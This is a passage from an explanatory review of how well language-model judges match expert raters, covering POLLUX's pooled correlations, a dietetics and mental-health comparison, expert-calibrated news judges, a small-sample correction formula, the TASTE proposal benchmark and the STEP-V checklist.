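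The problem is that the researchers pooled scores on different criteria. Suppose experts score 100 responses for repetition, giving 90 of them a 2 and ten a 1. They score the same responses for initiative, giving 90 a 0 and ten a 1. A judge that reads none of the responses gives each one a 2 for repetition and a 0 for initiative. Its scores on each criterion never vary, so they carry no information about how the responses differ. Yet over the 200 pooled scores, its correlation with the experts is 0.95, because repetition scores are usually high and initiative scores are usually low.

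POLLUX's average scores differ widely by criterion, with 1.99 for repetition, 0.57 for literacy and 0.09 for initiative. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, a judge that gave every response the average score for each criterion would reach a correlation of roughly 0.75 on the 13 criteria that apply to every response. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.753 also covers the other criteria, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but a judge could clearly achieve most of that correlation without reading the responses.

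Martynov and colleagues acknowledge that pooling scores across criteria can raise the correlation between the judge and the experts even if they barely agree on any single criterion. They pooled anyway because three-point scales produce many tied scores, which make the correlation for a single criterion low and unstable.

Their figures for average error are more useful because they cover each criterion separately. The right-hand column below shows the error, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, from giving every response the same score, whichever of 0, 1 and 2 gives the lowest error.

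| Criterion | GPT-4o's average error | Error from one constant score |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Clarity | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Consistency with real-world facts | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| General impression | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Depth of elaboration | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creativity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Meter in verse | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Literacy | 1.54 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o was clearly useful for judging general impression and somewhat useful for facts. It did no better than a constant score on depth and creativity, and far worse on literacy and meter, where its typical error was more than half the length of the scale. Its tiny error on repetition means little because almost every response deserves a 2. Newer models may well judge verse and Russian spelling better, but anyone can compare a new judge with a constant score in a few minutes.

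### Using a judge to shorten the list

Szymanski and colleagues propose that model judges cheaply eliminate the weakest of many models and that experts then compare the rest. The rankings in POLLUX can be used to check this approach. On the tasks kept out of training, the experts' top four were Claude, o1, GPT-4o and GigaChat. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and POLLUX 32B, acting as judges, all had the same top four as each other, in varying order, with T-Pro in place of GigaChat.

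All three judges overrated T-Pro. POLLUX 32B is a fine-tuned version of T-Pro, so a preference for its own style could explain its error, but not the other two judges' errors. For screening, the mistake would have done little harm, because the experts' three favorites still passed the screen and the experts would soon have found T-Pro's faults. Rating four models instead of seven also saves 43% of the rating time. Wrongly eliminating a good model is more serious, because no expert sees its outputs. A designer can guard against this by keeping more models than seems necessary. One test with seven models is weak evidence, but here the judges screened better than the crowd criteria would have.

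### Specialists against a model judge

The study of dietitians and psychologists shows what a language model judge misses in specialist work. The researchers wrote 25 prompts for each field, on subjects such as managing a disease through diet or coping with anxiety. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt. Ten experts per field and a GPT-4 judge then chose the better response in each pair. The researchers also tested the judge with instructions to act as an expert, and later had ten lay raters per field make the same comparisons.

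| Agreement on the better response | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay raters | 80% | 80% |

The plain judge's agreement with experts was about halfway between the 50% expected by chance and the rate at which experts agreed with each other. It agreed more often with lay raters than with experts, which the researchers suspect is because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences.

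These percentages come from 25 prompts per field, so each prompt accounts for 4 percentage points. Telling the judge to act as an expert therefore improved agreement by one prompt in each field. The study also reports agreement on separate qualities, such as 56% on accuracy in dietetics and 80% in mental health. Each of these figures comes from about ten prompts, which is too few to show which qualities a judge can assess well.

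The written explanations are better evidence. One psychologist called a response harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked harmful advice like this and tended to treat more detailed responses as clearer. Psychologists often preferred the shorter response because too much information could worry or confuse a client. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably notice more of these dangers. The experiment is easy to repeat, and designers should repeat it with a current judge before relying on one in their own field.

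### Teaching a judge the experts' standards

A designer can give a judge the experts' rules instead of asking for its opinion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds such judges, did this for news. Senior experts evaluated model responses in interviews and explained their reasoning, which staff turned into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of responses, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The company then kept revising the judge until it reproduced those labels about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or until it stopped improving.

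The results below are for items the company had not used to adjust the judge. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the raters decided | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge against the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types a source belongs to | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
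| Whether a response is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a response that isn't neutral leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The company also had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, write their own rubrics for source quality without seeing any expert labels. The judge with the experts' standards reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 in detecting bad sources, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The paper concludes that a capable model still needs expert guidance.

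That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The experts defined a bad source as one that is commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence, and the agents had to guess this definition. The comparison shows that a judge does better when given the rules. It doesn't show how much the interviews and repeated revisions add, because no judge received the written standards alone. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to test the contribution of each part. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the answer.

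The judge was much weaker at scoring whole responses. Its scores for the overall quality of a response's sources correlated at only 0.37 with the experts', though this still beat the agents' 0.14 and 0.16. Most responses probably cite a similar mix of sources, so their averages are close together and a few wrong labels can change their order. Designers should therefore test a judge on the figure they intend to publish, because a judge that labels individual sources well may still rank responses badly.

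Calibration also takes expert time. The company spent several hundred hours on interviews across several fields, and has to build new standards for each field. If calibrating a judge takes 300 hours, and experts need 20 minutes to score a response on four criteria, the judge starts saving expert time after 900 responses. Five models answering 180 prompts each produce that many responses. For a smaller evaluation, having the experts score everything takes less of their time.

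### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, suggests a cheaper use of experts. They label perhaps 50 to 100 responses, and the designer uses the labels to correct the judge's scores on a much larger set. One standard way to do this is:

corrected average = experts' average on the sample + b × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the sample)

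Here b is how much the experts' score rises, on average, when the judge's score rises by one point. The formula adjusts for a sample that happened to be easier or harder than the rest. If the judge has scored far more responses than the experts, n expert labels become as informative as n / (1 − r²) expert labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores on that criterion.

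| Correlation on one criterion | What 100 expert labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.75 | 229 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A judge with a true correlation of 0.75 more than doubles the effective number of expert labels, while one with 0.3 adds almost nothing. The pooled correlations in POLLUX can therefore mislead designers. A designer who relied on GPT-4o's 0.753 would expect 100 expert labels combined with the judge's scores to be as informative as 229 expert labels alone, even for creativity, where the judge did no better than a constant score.

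The correction has to be made separately for each model. On the POLLUX tasks kept out of training, GPT-4o's average score exceeded the experts' by 0.17 for Claude's responses and by 0.46 for T-Pro's. Subtracting the same amount from both would leave T-Pro in first place. Five models with 100 labels each require 500 expert ratings per criterion, or about $2,600 at $100 an hour.

The sample must also be random. The review recommends having experts also label risky or borderline cases, which makes sense when someone has to decide what to do with those responses. The designer should keep these labels separate from the random sample, because borderline cases aren't typical and would bias the correction.

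### When even experts find the judging hard

Some judgements are about whether an idea is worth pursuing, which no rubric can fully define. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference of experienced safety researchers. To get reliable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the 92 pairs judged with strong confidence. The team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels on 77% of these pairs, while Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%.

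With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the gap between models and people. Baig and colleagues removed the judgements that researchers were unsure of, which raises human agreement. Also, when the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time. For now, a designer should test a model judge against experts in the field before using it to choose between research proposals.

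### STEP-V

The same review offers a checklist called STEP-V for choosing between human and model raters. Its five items are stakes, task type, evaluator availability, purpose and volume.

| Consideration | What the designer asks | Example that needs experts | Example that suits a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What happens if a bad response passes? | Medical advice | Marketing slogans |
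| Task type | Is there a right answer to check against? | Legal reasoning | Extracting data from a form |
| Evaluator availability | Who can the designer actually hire? | The court has three judges to spare | Nobody qualified is needed |
| Purpose | Is this for early development, a check before release, or monitoring afterwards? | A check before release | Comparing weekly versions |
| Volume | How many responses need a score? | 200 drafts | A million chats |

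Suppose a court wants a model to draft rulings. The stakes are high, the task is open-ended, and the few people qualified to assess the drafts are busy. Before the court adopts the model, legal experts should score a modest number of drafts against a detailed rubric. Once the model is producing thousands of drafts, an LLM judge can check that each one has every required part and send doubtful cases to a lawyer.

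*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* bases the requirements for using a judge on the stakes. For low stakes, a judge can be the main rater if it agrees acceptably with the relevant people, gives stable scores when its instructions are reworded, and has no strong bias, such as towards long responses. For medium stakes, the designer should also recalibrate it regularly with new human ratings and have people review uncertain cases. For high stakes, a judge should only assist the experts, for example by screening responses or checking narrow points.

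These rules are reasonable, but they don't give a number for "acceptable" agreement. If the benchmark is how often experts agree with each other, GPT-4's 64% was too low, since the dietitians reached 75%. STEP-V also helps least when the stakes are high and experts are scarce, which is when designers most need help. Its five considerations then conflict, and the checklist has no rule for weighing them. The review presents worked examples, but it doesn't test whether designers who use STEP-V produce better evaluations.

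The review warns that the approach can fail if all the available raters share the same bias. This is a risk when a designer without experts combines lay raters with a model judge. In the study of dietitians and psychologists, the judge agreed with lay raters 80% of the time, so the two would have seemed to confirm each other, including on responses that the experts rejected.
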